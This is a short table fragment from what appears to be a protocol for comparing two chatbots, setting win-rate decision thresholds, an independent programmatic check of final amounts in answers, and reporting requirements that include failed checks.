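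| Decision, with about 270 decisive judgments | 56% or more: A is better. 44% or less: B is better. 45–55%: equivalent within 10 points. Otherwise: undecided | More than 40% of comparisons are ties: add questions and recalculate these limits |
| Independent measure | A program compares the final amount in every answer with the correct one | It favours the other chatbot: review the questions on which the measures disagree |
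| Report | Win rate and interval, both kinds of tie, results by question type, settings, dates and every check, including failures | Readers have a different mix of questions: let them reweight the results |
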